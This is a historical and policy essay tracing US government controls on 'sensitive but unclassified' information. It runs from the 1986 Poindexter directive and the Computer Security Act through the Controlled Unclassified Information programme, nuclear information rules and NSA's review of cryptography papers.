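No database company sued the government, so Congress settled the dispute. On 27 June 1985 Representative Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, introduced a bill to give NBS the lead on computer security research and training guidelines for federal employees. The full committee unanimously approved a rewritten version on 4 June 1986, according to CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation*. Poindexter issued his directive almost five months later. The bill eventually came to a vote under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which it did not get.

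Glickman and Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, tried again on 6 January 1987 with a new bill, H.R. 145. It made NBS responsible for security standards on unclassified federal computers and reduced NSA to an adviser. Brooks, who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, had written the 1965 law under which NBS, a civilian agency, set computer standards. NSDD-145 had given NSA part of that job.

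Both men also objected to how the administration had made the policy. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and take comments on it. Glickman pointed out that an administration could avoid both this process and congressional oversight by calling the same text a national security directive. Brooks thought national policy should not come from "the basement of the White House and the back rooms of the Pentagon".

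### The hearings

Brooks invited Poindexter to explain the directive to his subcommittee on 25 February. Poindexter had resigned the previous November over the Iran-contra affair, in which White House officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Brooks promised not to ask about Iran, but Poindexter still refused to testify. Ken de Graffenreid, who had convened the group that began drafting NSDD-145, also refused, saying he had agreed not to discuss his White House work. "They don't want to talk about anything," Brooks complained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel to Subpoena Poindexter to Explain Curbs on Data*. The subcommittee voted unanimously to subpoena both men. It did not subpoena Frank Carlucci, the new national security adviser, who also declined to appear.

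Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office supported the bill in his testimony, *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (Socolar, 1987), but warned that it could cause some of the same trouble as the directive. Although marking a file "sensitive" meant only that an agency had to guard it against unauthorised disclosure, and left open who was entitled to read it, he thought marked files would inevitably become harder to get. He asked Congress to state explicitly that the bill did not change the Freedom of Information Act. He also suggested that agencies give public notice before designating a system as sensitive, explain why, and let people comment.

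On 26 February database companies, engineers and civil liberties lawyers testified, and all supported the bill's general aim. Defense Department officials assured the members that NSDD-145 gave the department no new control over who could read unclassified information. They said it did not apply to information in the private sector, or to government records that the Freedom of Information Act made public. If these assurances were sincere, the officials had little reason to oppose writing them into law.

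Poindexter finally appeared before Brooks's committee on 17 March and invoked the Fifth Amendment. Carlucci, Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft testified at the same hearing and offered to work with Congress on a compromise between the bill and NSDD-145.

### Why the White House gave up the 1986 directive

By then the administration had withdrawn the Poindexter directive. Carlucci wrote to Brooks on 12 March and again on 17 March. Howard Baker, Reagan's new chief of staff and a former Senate majority leader, wrote that the White House had "moved promptly to rescind the policy directive". Physics Today's *White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) dated Baker's letter 17 March, but 16 March is more likely, because the Office of Technology Assessment gave that date in a note listing each letter separately, and the House Committee on Science,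 Space and Technology dated the withdrawal to the same day. The magazine may have used the date of the hearing.

Baker did not mention the directive's opponents. The House committee gave them part of the credit for the withdrawal, which it said followed negotiations with the committees handling H.R. 145. The committee had an obvious interest in believing that its hearings had worked. Physics Today attributed the withdrawal more to Iran-contra. The Tower Commission, which investigated the affair, had criticised the administration's obsession with secrecy and its poor procedures for hearing challenges to new policies. The magazine thought Reagan's new advisers wanted to get the White House out of another fight on the same subject.

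The directive outlasted Poindexter by nearly four months, so his departure alone does not explain its end. Nor did the White House give up secret policymaking in general. It ordered a review of NSDD-145, which officials had also written in secret, but left it in force. It withdrew only the document that the witnesses had attacked most heavily and that H.R. 145 would probably have overridden anyway. This suggests that Congress and the organised opposition were the main cause.

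Iran-contra probably explains why the White House gave in so quickly. Glickman's earlier bill had failed only months before, so a stronger administration might have expected to defeat the new bill too. But in March 1987 the directive's author was refusing to answer questions under oath, and his successors had little reason to fight for his policy.

### NSA or NBS?

The withdrawal removed a definition but left open which agency would write security standards for civilian computers. Under NSDD-145, NSA still shared that job with NBS. Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to NSA's director, wrote in a memorandum that NSA had "engineered" NSDD-145.

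NSA had a good practical case. Its computer security centre employed about 300 people, while NBS had about ten professionals working on computer security standards and a budget of at most $10 million a year. Lieutenant General Odom, NSA's director, told Congress that the bill would have NBS duplicate NSA's existing work. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption equipment to military and private customers, found NSA more pragmatic and methodical on communications security than NBS. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NBS, conceded that NSA had technical skills his agency lacked and would probably never acquire, but he thought the bill would let the two agencies complement each other.

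The case against NSA rested on its other job, reading foreign communications. The dispute over the Data Encryption Standard showed why this mattered. NBS had published how the standard worked, so any mathematician could look for flaws in it, and users kept their messages secret by keeping their keys secret. NSA planned to stop certifying products based on the standard after January 1988 and to offer its own secret methods instead, sealed inside tamper-proof modules. Customers could generally keep their existing certified equipment, and the government could keep using the standard for electronic funds transfers.

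This plan would give companies and civilian agencies strong, inexpensive equipment from the country's leading experts on codes. It would also let NSA limit exports of the modules, which would make it harder for foreign governments to protect their messages with American designs. But buyers would have to trust a design they could not inspect, from an agency that benefited when other people's codes were weak. Jack Brooks complained that NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything".

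The Office of Technology Assessment expected secret modules to discourage private invention, because few customers would want a competing product that NSA had not certified. It also noted that the government had no standard for public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Commerce needed such a standard, and the office treated its absence as an example of what happens when a useful invention threatens intelligence gathering.

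The office compared several ways to divide the work. If NSA ran everything, it could best protect its ability to intercept foreign messages, but businesses would probably resent its control and invent less. Giving civilian standards to NBS, roughly as H.R. 145 proposed, would serve businesses and civilian agencies better, but good American codes might spread abroad and make NSA's work harder. No arrangement would achieve every goal, but the office concluded that policymaking centred on the Defense Department, and NSA in particular, would make it difficult to weigh the goals against each other.

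NSA's lack of neutrality is a better argument for NBS than any claim about technical skill. NSA may well have written better standards, but it could not judge impartially how much intelligence the country should give up to make banks safer.

### The Computer Security Act

The administration accepted most of this. On 12 May 1987 James Miller, the budget director, wrote that NBS could treat NSA's technical guidelines as advisory, and that the secretary of commerce could issue different standards where civilian agencies needed them. Agencies could still ask the President to review a standard. The administration would support the bill on those terms.

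The House passed it in June. GovInfo's *Computer Security Act*, an index to the *Congressional Record*, lists the Senate's debate under 21 December, and Reagan signed the act on 8 January 1988. It gave NBS, which became NIST later that year, responsibility for standards to protect sensitive information on unclassified federal computers. The act also set up a procedure that outsiders could follow:

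- Agencies had six months to identify their computer systems that held sensitive information, and a year to write a security plan for each one.
- They had to send the plans to NBS and NSA for comment, and the budget office could reject them.
- Agencies had to train employees who managed, used or operated these systems.
- The secretary of commerce could make standards compulsory. Only the President could overrule him, and the President had to notify Congress and publish the decision.
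- A new advisory board had a chairman and twelve members, eight of them from outside the government. At least one of the four government members had to come from NSA.

According to the House committee, the bill would cancel the authority claimed in NSDD-145 over systems containing unclassified information. The act did not apply to classified systems, or to those that agencies used for intelligence, code work related to national security, command of military forces, or weapons. NSA kept its authority over these systems.

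### Another broad definition

Congress defined "sensitive" almost as loosely as Poindexter had. The word covered any unclassified information whose loss, misuse, or unauthorised access or modification could harm "the national interest", the running of federal programmes or the privacy that the Privacy Act protects. In 1984 the drafters of NSDD-145 had removed "the national interest", among other phrases, in favour of something narrower. John Richardson of the IEEE, an engineers' representative who supported the bill, still found its definition too broad and general. The wording set a very modest limit. The House Committee on Science, Space and Technology commented that it "allows the possibility that some unclassified information may not be sensitive".

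The act's definition improved on the directive in one respect. Poindexter's definition had covered harm from any disclosure, including an official one. The act's referred to unauthorised access, which does not occur when an agency chooses to release its own report.

Section 8 did much more to make the definition tolerable. Under its first part, nobody could read the act as authority to withhold information that someone had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. This was the safeguard Socolar had asked for in February. The second part dealt with the database companies' complaint. Nothing in the act authorised a federal agency to restrict or control the collection, disclosure, use or sale of three kinds of information:

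1. privately owned information;
2. information that the Freedom of Information Act or another law made available to the public;
3. information in the public domain.

The rule applied to information in any medium, so typing a public report into a computer gave the government no new power over it. The House committee noted that some officials had recently shown interest in restricting or monitoring the use of Lexis and Nexis. Section 8, it explained, made clear that the act gave them no authority to do so. The committee called the act "strictly neutral" on public disclosure and denied any intention to authorise a formal new category of information.

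Under the act, the National Library of Medicine might well call a database containing abstracts of published drug trials sensitive, because a doctor relying on an altered abstract could harm a patient. The library would then have to control who could change the records, keep backups and train its staff. But it could not cite the act as a reason to turn away a foreign doctor or to tell Dialog to stop selling searches.

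Because of Section 8, an official who applied the act's definition too broadly gave his own agency more paperwork, whereas overuse of Poindexter's definition might have denied readers access to information. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that agencies might need to write about 10,000 security plans, each taking one or two weeks of staff time, and that the plans and their review would cost $10 million to $20 million over two years. It also expected about three million federal and contractor employees to need some training.

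Agencies did not rush to call everything sensitive. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) found that 50 of 85 agencies had submitted all their plans by the January 1989 deadline and another 11 had submitted some. Seventeen reported that they had no systems with sensitive information. Some of the 17 may have underused the label to avoid the work, whereas critics had feared overuse.

Section 8 established that the act gave agencies no new power to withhold information, but it also left their existing powers in place. An agency could still decline to publish a report that no law required it to publish, and it might be more inclined to do so if the report was marked "sensitive." Congress did not adopt Socolar's proposal for public notice and comment, which would have made such decisions easier to see. In his signing statement, Reagan (1988) took the same neutral position as the House committee, writing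 that the act would "neither expand nor restrict" the government's duties under the Freedom of Information Act.

Kenneth Allen of the Information Industry Association thought the law left some of the companies' concerns unaddressed but called it "a tremendous step forward".

### The directive that survived

Allen's remark comes from *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (Agres, 1988), a news report that also makes the common mistake of saying that Carlucci rescinded a 1984 memorandum that created the "sensitive but unclassified" category. Carlucci actually withdrew Poindexter's 1986 document, and NSDD-145, the 1984 directive, remained in force for another three years and four months. Agres's earlier report in the same newspaper, *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* (November 1987), was more accurate. There, Agres wrote that the administration had not revised the directive that gave NSA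 the lead, and that NSA was still setting policy.

Opponents got the 1986 directive withdrawn in March 1987, but NSDD-145, the 1984 directive behind it, remained in force. The two are easy to confuse because the later directive took its authority from the earlier one and people attacked them together. NSDD-145 still told agencies to protect sensitive unclassified information, without defining it, and NSA's director was still the National Manager. Ten months later, the Computer Security Act took away much of NSA's authority over unclassified computer systems. But NSA kept its staff, budget and expertise, and NIST needed its help.

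### The agreement of 1989

In late March 1989 the two agencies agreed on how to carry out the act. Vice Admiral William Studeman signed for NSA and Kammer, by then acting director of NIST, signed for NIST, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989).

The agreement created a working group with three members from each agency. The group would review plans for new security techniques before they were made public, to ensure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there it could go through the National Security Council to the President. Neither agency could act on the matter until it was resolved.

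In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) told a House subcommittee in May that the agreement appeared to give NSA more than the consulting role Congress had intended. The act required the President to act openly to overturn a standard issued by the secretary of commerce. But NSA could use the agreement to take its objection to the President before Commerce issued the standard, so Congress might never learn that one was being prepared.

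NIST replied that the review covered only proposed research projects and gave the working group no power to approve standards. Socolar pointed out that even so, NSA could delay a project that NIST considered worthwhile. Each agency had three votes, so NIST could not overrule an NSA objection, and delay suited NSA because it wanted less published research on codes.

NIST made other concessions. It agreed to accept NSA's ratings of secure computers without re-evaluating the machines, and to ask for NSA's help on all matters involving cryptography. The agreement listed research for NSA to do but none for NIST. Some of this was sensible, since a few people at NIST could hardly repeat the work of hundreds at NSA. The agreement did not legally bind the secretary of commerce, so a determined secretary could have insisted on the powers in the act. But NIST would have had trouble defying the agency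 that supplied most of its technical advice. Socolar believed NSA was keeping "an influence the act was designed to diminish".

### National Security Directive 42

President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 on 5 July 1990 with National Security Directive 42, the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems*. The title deliberately repeated "national security" because the directive applied only to "national security systems", meaning those that held classified information or served the intelligence and military purposes that Congress had exempted from the Computer Security Act. It gave no one authority to set policy for other systems. Programmes begun under the Carter and Reagan directives could continue if they were relevant to national security systems, but officials could not apply them to computers covered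 by the act.

Within those limits, little changed. NSA's director remained the National Manager and could approve all security standards and equipment for these systems, though he now had to coordinate with NIST as the act required. The committee that wrote the policies got a new name but kept its 22 seats, and an assistant secretary of defense still chaired it. The new directive rescinded NSDD-145 but made an exception for "ongoing telecommunications protection activities" under NSDD-145 and Carter's directive.

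NIST (1991) welcomed the act and the new directive in a bulletin to federal agencies, saying they had clarified which agency did what. The directive was classified, so readers outside the government could not check this. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a public interest group, requested a copy in September 1990. In April 1992 the National Security Council released most of the text, withheld about two paragraphs, and explained that the document's format was also classified.

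## What happened to the label after 1987?

The White House withdrew Poindexter's definition in March 1987, but the Energy Department still used it, almost word for word, in a December 1995 security glossary. Knezo found that other agencies based their definitions on the Computer Security Act, the Freedom of Information Act or both. Congress had intended the Computer Security Act's definition for protecting computer systems, but by the late 1990s agencies were using it to label documents and limit who could read them.

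### From computers to documents

In 1995 the State Department replaced an older marking, "Limited Official Use", with "Sensitive But Unclassified" (SBU). Its manual defined SBU as information that qualified for exemption under the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act. The department told its embassies that the label would keep classified material to a minimum and let them share delicate information with people who needed it, including locally hired staff.

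Those aims were sensible, but the definition used the exemptions for a new purpose. An exemption lets an agency withhold a requested record, and the agency can judge the record by the circumstances at the time of the request. State Department employees now had to make a similar judgement when they wrote the document, before anyone had asked for it. A memo advising an ambassador might deserve protection only until the ambassador announced the decision, but it would still carry the label afterward. The manual's examples also included information that "could have a negative impact upon foreign policy or relations", although the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for foreign policy secrets covers only classified records.

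The Agency for International Development made a more obvious mistake that November when it told its staff that the exemption for records that another law keeps confidential had been interpreted to cover "statutes such as the Computer Security Act of 1987". Congress had ruled this out in section 8 of that act.

In 1997, the Defense Department told staff to handle "sensitive" information, as the Computer Security Act defined it, under the same "For Official Use Only" stamp as records that might be exempt from release. The next year, in a regulation on countering electronic surveillance, it applied the act's definition to the phrase "sensitive but unclassified". This gave the phrase an official definition, although no statute had ever defined it and Congress had written the wording for another purpose.

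In 1995 the Navy decided that all the unclassified information on its computers was sensitive, partly because the machines were connected and their data could reveal more when combined. This is defensible as a rule for computers, since protecting a whole network to one standard may be cheaper than sorting every file. But the Navy then told users of its contractor-rating system that "essentially all business conducted within the federal government" was SBU, which made the label too broad to show which documents were sensitive.

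The 1997 secrecy commission, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, asked agencies which markings they used. Its *Rethinking Classification* reports that they had at least 52 for unclassified information. A House subcommittee had counted 62 in 1971, so 25 years of complaints had apparently made little difference, although the two counts may have used different methods. Virtually any employee could decide what to mark, and few people checked.

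The commission found that officials sometimes mistook these markings for a fourth level of classification. Some also admitted that they had classified documents that did not qualify, because they did not trust other agencies to protect them otherwise. This is one of the better arguments for a middle category, because a reliable one might reduce the number of wrongly classified documents.

The existing markings were unreliable because readers often could not tell what they required. In *Classifying a document?* (Route Fifty, 1998), a columnist described reviewing a small agency that used about two dozen of them. The columnist singled out "limited official use", a marking whose reader "has no idea what can or cannot be done with the document".

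### New guidance after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave agencies a stronger reason to withhold unclassified information, such as the floor plans of public buildings. On 19 March 2002 Andrew Card, George W. Bush's chief of staff, gave agencies 90 days to review their records on weapons of mass destruction, and any other information that someone could misuse to harm the country's security or its people, and report back.

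The Justice Department and the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, sent instructions with Card's memorandum. They told agencies to consider every applicable exemption when someone requested sensitive information about homeland security. They particularly recommended the exemptions for internal personnel rules and confidential business information.

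The Justice Department read the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for personnel rules as covering any record that would help someone get around a law or an agency's rules, which could include a description of a dam's weak points. Attorney General John Ashcroft encouraged agencies to use this reading in October 2001, when he also promised to defend any refusal to release records that had a "sound legal basis". His predecessor, Janet Reno, had told agencies to release records unless they could foresee harm. The House committee responsible for the act rejected Ashcroft's standard in 2002 and again in 2003. The Supreme Court ended the broad reading of the exemption in 2011, in a case about the Navy's maps of an explosives depot.

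The 2002 guidance was narrower than Poindexter's directive because it concerned security and safety rather than every federal interest. Unlike the directive, it instructed agencies to weigh the benefits of exchanging scientific information case by case. But it left agencies without a common definition of SBU.

In February 2002 the Defense Department released a draft rule that would have required researchers to get its approval before discussing or publishing the findings of any unclassified research it paid for. In 1982 the department had asked only for a chance to comment on papers. The draft was also hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, which the White House had reaffirmed three months earlier. Academics objected, and the department withdrew the draft.

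Restrictions in individual contracts were harder to fight than a draft rule for the whole department, which everyone could see and attack. A university that objected to a contract clause had to argue with its own sponsor. In 2004 two university associations listed 138 cases in which research awards came with limits on publication or on foreign researchers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls*.

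Congress had also made the old definition of "sensitive" obsolete with the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which required agencies to rate all their information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. An agency could, for example, give an airliner's safety file strong protection against tampering and still let people read it. By the end of 2006, many agencies had not fully adopted the new ratings, and some still argued that SBU information was exempt from release simply because it was SBU.

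### The "faux secrets" hearing

On 14 March 2006 Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican, held a hearing on what he called "pseudo-secrets". He and Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, had asked several departments how many documents they had marked SBU or something similar over four years. The departments replied that there were too many to estimate. Waxman added that he and Shays had asked three agencies for the restricted documents themselves and received none, according to the hearing transcript, *Drowning in a Sea of Faux Secrets* (House Committee on Government Reform, 2006).

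The Government Accountability Office had examined the "official use only" labels at the Defense and Energy Departments and found no clear standards. Almost anyone could apply the labels. Shays complained that nobody could remove a label unless someone requested the document, and that person first had to know it existed.

Shays's favourite example was an audit of how inspectors screened lorries carrying Canadian rubbish into the United States. The 18-page audit was marked "for official use only", and the public version was a single page. He joked that there was "a great deal the public should never know about Canadian garbage". A smuggler might well learn something from an account of what the inspectors missed, but an outsider could not tell from the label whether the other 17 pages were withheld to protect the border or to protect the inspectors.

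Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, told the hearing that the Bush administration had created more than 50 new designations, including "Sensitive But Unclassified" and "For Official Use Only". Both labels were much older, and the secrecy commission had counted at least 52 designations in 1997. Kucinich may have mistaken the total number of designations for the number of new ones.

Shays also worried that these labels stopped agencies from sharing information about terrorists with each other. This argument appealed to officials who cared little about public access, and it gave the executive branch its own reason to replace the labels.

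### How CUI works

Bush had begun that work three months before the hearing. On 16 December 2005 he instructed agencies to standardise how they designated, marked and handled SBU information, and to send recommendations to the Director of National Intelligence. In 2008 he adopted the name "Controlled Unclassified Information" for material related to terrorism. Executive Order 13556, which President Barack Obama signed on 4 November 2010, extended the category to all unclassified information that needed controls. The National Archives became responsible for the programme and delegated it to ISOO.

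Agencies had to wait almost six more years for the detailed rule, which dates from 14 September 2016, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *CUI Executive Agent (EA)* (2016). An official who follows the rule does roughly this:

1. Find a law, regulation or government-wide policy that requires or permits controls on the information. If there isn't one, the information is not CUI.
2. Find the matching category in a public registry, which lists more than 100 of them.
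3. Mark the document and apply the standard safeguards, or stricter ones if the law in question demands them.
4. Share it with people who need it for a lawful government purpose.
5. Remove the controls when the information no longer needs them.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* limits the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) programme to information that already requires protection under another authority. Under the Poindexter directive, an official could start from a concern about harm, but such a concern alone does not make information CUI.

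The Agriculture Department's corn forecast would still qualify for the label in the week before publication, because a criminal statute forbids officials from leaking crop figures early. An abstract of a published drug trial normally would not, because no law requires the government to withhold published abstracts. A physics preprint reporting fundamental research would not qualify either, unless a statute covered it.

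Obama's order also included two safeguards that Poindexter's directive lacked. Marking a record as CUI does not affect whether the law requires an agency to disclose it, and officials who have significant doubt about whether something is CUI are supposed to leave it unmarked.

### Half-finished after fifteen years

Agencies were supposed to have their own CUI policies by the end of 2020. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) shows how 15 cabinet departments and 67 other agencies described their progress:

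| Requirement | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency policy | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Physical safeguards | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Safeguards on computer systems | 41% | 54% | 5% |

These figures may overstate the agencies' progress, since the agencies reported on themselves. The CIA did not expect to finish its policy until the end of 2026. Finishing a policy also does not ensure that employees follow it. The Energy Department had completed its policy, but UCOR, one of its contractors, set 1 September 2026 as the date for switching from "Official Use Only" to CUI.

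ISOO blamed part of the delay on the pandemic and part on the White House. In June 2022 the National Security Council staff began reviewing whether to revise or replace Obama's order. Many agencies slowed or stopped their work while they waited for new rules. The staff identified some improvements but had produced no new policy by the end of 2024.

The government has since recommitted itself to the programme. On 2 September 2026 ISOO (2026) cancelled both its guidance about the 2022 review and the 2020 deadlines, which most agencies had missed. It did not set new deadlines, but it reminded agencies that Obama's order already required them to have a programme. They have to appoint a senior official to run it, train staff, inspect themselves every year, attach an end date or event to all CUI, and have a procedure for resolving challenges to a marking. ISOO's list of guidance includes a further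 CUI notice dated 4 November, so the programme was still running late in 2026.

### The bill for contractors

Companies and universities that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) for the government have to secure it on their own computers. The Defense Department imposes this duty through its contracts, which require the safeguards in NIST Special Publication 800-171. NIST still writes the security standards, as Congress directed in 1987, but the department decides how to enforce this one on its suppliers.

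For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to assess themselves. In 2019 it began a scheme called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check them more thoroughly. The rule establishing the scheme took effect on 16 December 2024 (Federal Register, 2025). From 10 November 2026, many companies would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor to win new contracts involving CUI.

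The Pentagon suspended that requirement on 13 July 2026. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and unacceptable bureaucracy, especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) includes an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion, and government research suggested that many of them would leave the defence industry.

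Contractors still have to protect CUI and assess their own compliance. A task force is reviewing the scheme. Its request for suggestions drew more than 1,100 responses, DefenseScoop reported. By late October, the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Civilian agencies have been slower to write CUI into their contracts. The government proposed a common contracting rule in January 2025 and revised it in June 2026. According to the National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026), the revised rule would cover every contract involving CUI except those for off-the-shelf products. Contractors would have 72 hours to report an incident, up from eight in the first version. Mishandling a document would count as an incident only if it led to actual harm, such as unauthorised disclosure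 or access.

The proposal would also make agencies list the CUI in each contract on a standard form. Contractors would generally have to protect only what was on the form, though a procedure would cover CUI that an agency had failed to mark. This limit is useful because an agency that marks too much as CUI can pass much of the cost to its contractors, whereas overusing the Computer Security Act's definition had mostly made work for the agency itself.

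### Did CUI cure the faults of 1986?

On paper, CUI answers most of the objections to Poindexter's directive:

| | Poindexter directive | CUI |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Anything whose disclosure, loss or alteration could harm a federal interest | Information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control |
| Public list of categories | None | The registry |
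| End of the label | No rule | A date or event that the agency has to give |
| Challenges | No procedure | Open to people authorised to hold the information |
| How the government adopted it | A directive it did not publish | A published order, then a regulation |

Defenders can fairly argue that CUI created few new restrictions. The government would have to protect tax returns, medical files and companies' trade secrets even without a common name for them. With one set of rules, a police force that receives a federal report can tell how to handle it. ISOO concedes that the programme has not yet ended inconsistent marking and unnecessary restrictions, but expects full adoption to help.

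A critic could argue that the government has made the middle category permanent. In 1987, Congress and the database companies could attack a single directive, but Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) rests on scores of separate laws and policies, so nobody could abolish it the same way. CUI also repeats Poindexter's mistake of putting a colleague's medical record and a drawing of a missile part under the same heading. The registry keeps them in separate categories, but an employee who sees only "CUI" at the top of a page may not know which kind of harm to guard against.

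Officials seem increasingly to see the whole category as a security matter. In June 2026, ISOO merged its notices on CUI with those on classified information, explaining that the government must consider both "as having national security implications" (ISOO 2026). The medical record rarely has such implications, though the missile part does. In May 2026, the Pentagon proposed making many contractors without security clearances report their foreign ownership, partly to protect sensitive unclassified information. At the time, this requirement applied mainly to companies cleared for classified work.

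The defenders have the better case on the definition. Requiring an official to name an existing authority is a real limit, and it would have excluded most of what alarmed the critics in 1986. The definition is weaker where it accepts a "government-wide policy" as that authority, because the executive branch can write one without Congress. Poindexter's directive applied to every department and might have qualified. An administration that tried this today would have to do it more openly, because the new category would appear in the registry.

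The critics are more persuasive about individual markings. The rules are much better than those of 1986, but half the agencies had not finished adopting them by late 2024, and officials still have little reason to leave a doubtful document unmarked. The challenge procedure is for people already allowed to see the information. Members of the public still have to find out that a wrongly marked report exists and file a Freedom of Information Act request for it.

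## Which narrower categories have lasted, and why?

CUI spans more than 100 kinds of information, but the government has also tried middle categories that covered a single subject, such as nuclear facilities, research on codes or two influenza papers. A middle category counts as stable here if it does not spread to information it was not meant for, turn into classification or fall out of use.

The SBU label failed because it was applied to more and more information, until the Navy used it for all the unclassified information on its computers. A lasting category isn't necessarily a good one, though. It could protect the wrong things for decades, and a short-lived category could still be useful.

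### Unclassified nuclear information

On 4 December 1981 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the Secretary of Energy restrict some unclassified information about nuclear weapons and facilities. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008) explains that officials and members of Congress feared terrorist attacks on the nuclear defence programme, partly because attackers could already find useful information in the public domain.

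The U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* (2021) sets out the test. The information has to concern atomic energy defence programmes and fall under one of three subjects:

- the design of facilities that produce or use nuclear material;
- security measures that protect these facilities, or nuclear material inside them or in transit;
- the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and their parts, if the government has already declassified the information.

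The Secretary then has to find that releasing the information could reasonably be expected to have a "significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on national defence. The release must have this effect by significantly increasing the likelihood that someone will make nuclear weapons illegally, or steal, divert or sabotage nuclear materials, equipment or facilities. Even then, the Secretary may apply only the minimum restrictions needed.

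A wiring diagram of the alarms at a plutonium storage site would probably pass this test, but an audit showing that the site's builders had overspent would pass only if it also described the alarms. Under the Poindexter directive, an official could have called the audit sensitive because releasing it might harm the agency's financial interests.

The law lets the Secretary estimate how much a document adds to the danger by comparing the present with a world in which the information had never been available. A drawing that had been in public libraries for years could therefore seem to add a lot, even though withholding it now would achieve little. By contrast, the Corson panel's gray areas excluded technology that the Soviets could get elsewhere.

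Restrictions under this law have legal force, unlike most "sensitive" stamps of the 1980s. The department can refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for the information, and anyone who spreads it without authorisation faces a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation and possibly criminal charges. But the Secretary must take public comments on any regulation, courts can review whether the law applies to a record, and the department cannot use the law to withhold information from the responsible congressional committees.

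The category has changed little in more than four decades. In January 1983, Congress limited it to defence programmes. In a 2007 Federal Register notice, the Energy Department said it covered only government information, so the department was not claiming power over what a private physicist might work out alone. The regulation was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw. The Department of Defense's *Unclassified Control Nuclear Information* shows that the label also survives as a category within CUI, with its own warning about penalties.

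This is good evidence that the boundary is stable, but it doesn't show how freely officials use the label within it. The law required quarterly reports for interested members of the public from 1983 until Congress dropped the requirement in 2013.

The category probably lasted because its subjects are concrete and one department holds both the information and the expertise to judge it. It also has few opponents, since hardly anyone outside the programme needs to know how the alarms work. People who live near a plant may have a good reason to study its design, but they are much less powerful than the database companies that fought Poindexter.

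### NSA's review of cryptography papers

Controlling research on codes was harder because many of the researchers did not work for the government. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the IEEE that papers at an upcoming symposium might break arms export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford, whose work with Whitfield Diffie had introduced public-key cryptography, presented his students' papers for them because a court case would have been riskier for the students. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act to restrict such research. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that the NSA's internal history called the bill "dead on arrival".

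Hellman had told Inman that a law would not help much even if the courts upheld it. In the *Hellman Transcript*, he recalled arguing that angry researchers would "give 100 talks" before they submitted a paper for publication, so NSA needed their cooperation.

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and NSA's general counsel. As Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains, they rejected compulsory review, partly because they had not been able to assess NSA's need for secrecy. They recommended a voluntary system instead:

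1. An author sends a paper to NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. NSA returns it promptly, with reasons for any changes or delays it wants, as far as it can give them.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the President's science adviser and two by NSA's director.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. The government had put a secrecy order on his encryption device, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. A National Science Foundation advisory committee also opposed the plan, calling it a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's duty to support basic research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

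Observers disagreed about whether researchers used the system. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, argued that it had failed and quoted a description of it as "all but officially ignored" from a book published in 1982, when the system was new. By Wallerstein's count that year, NSA had already handled about 46 papers and found security problems in only two, which it resolved with the authors. By 1984 researchers had submitted about 200 papers. NSA challenged nine, and the authors changed six and withdrew three. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year in 1982, so the 200 submissions were probably a large share of its output.

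Wallerstein thought cryptography suited this arrangement unusually well. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, and most of them knew each other. NSA used codes itself, so it could understand the papers, few of which threatened its work. In other fields, officials would have found it much harder to judge how a single paper might affect national security.

Some officials wanted a firmer system. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation gave a grant to Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA code, on condition that he hold back for up to 60 days any results that might need classification, while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same condition for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated different wording. NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might escape review, but the review never became compulsory.

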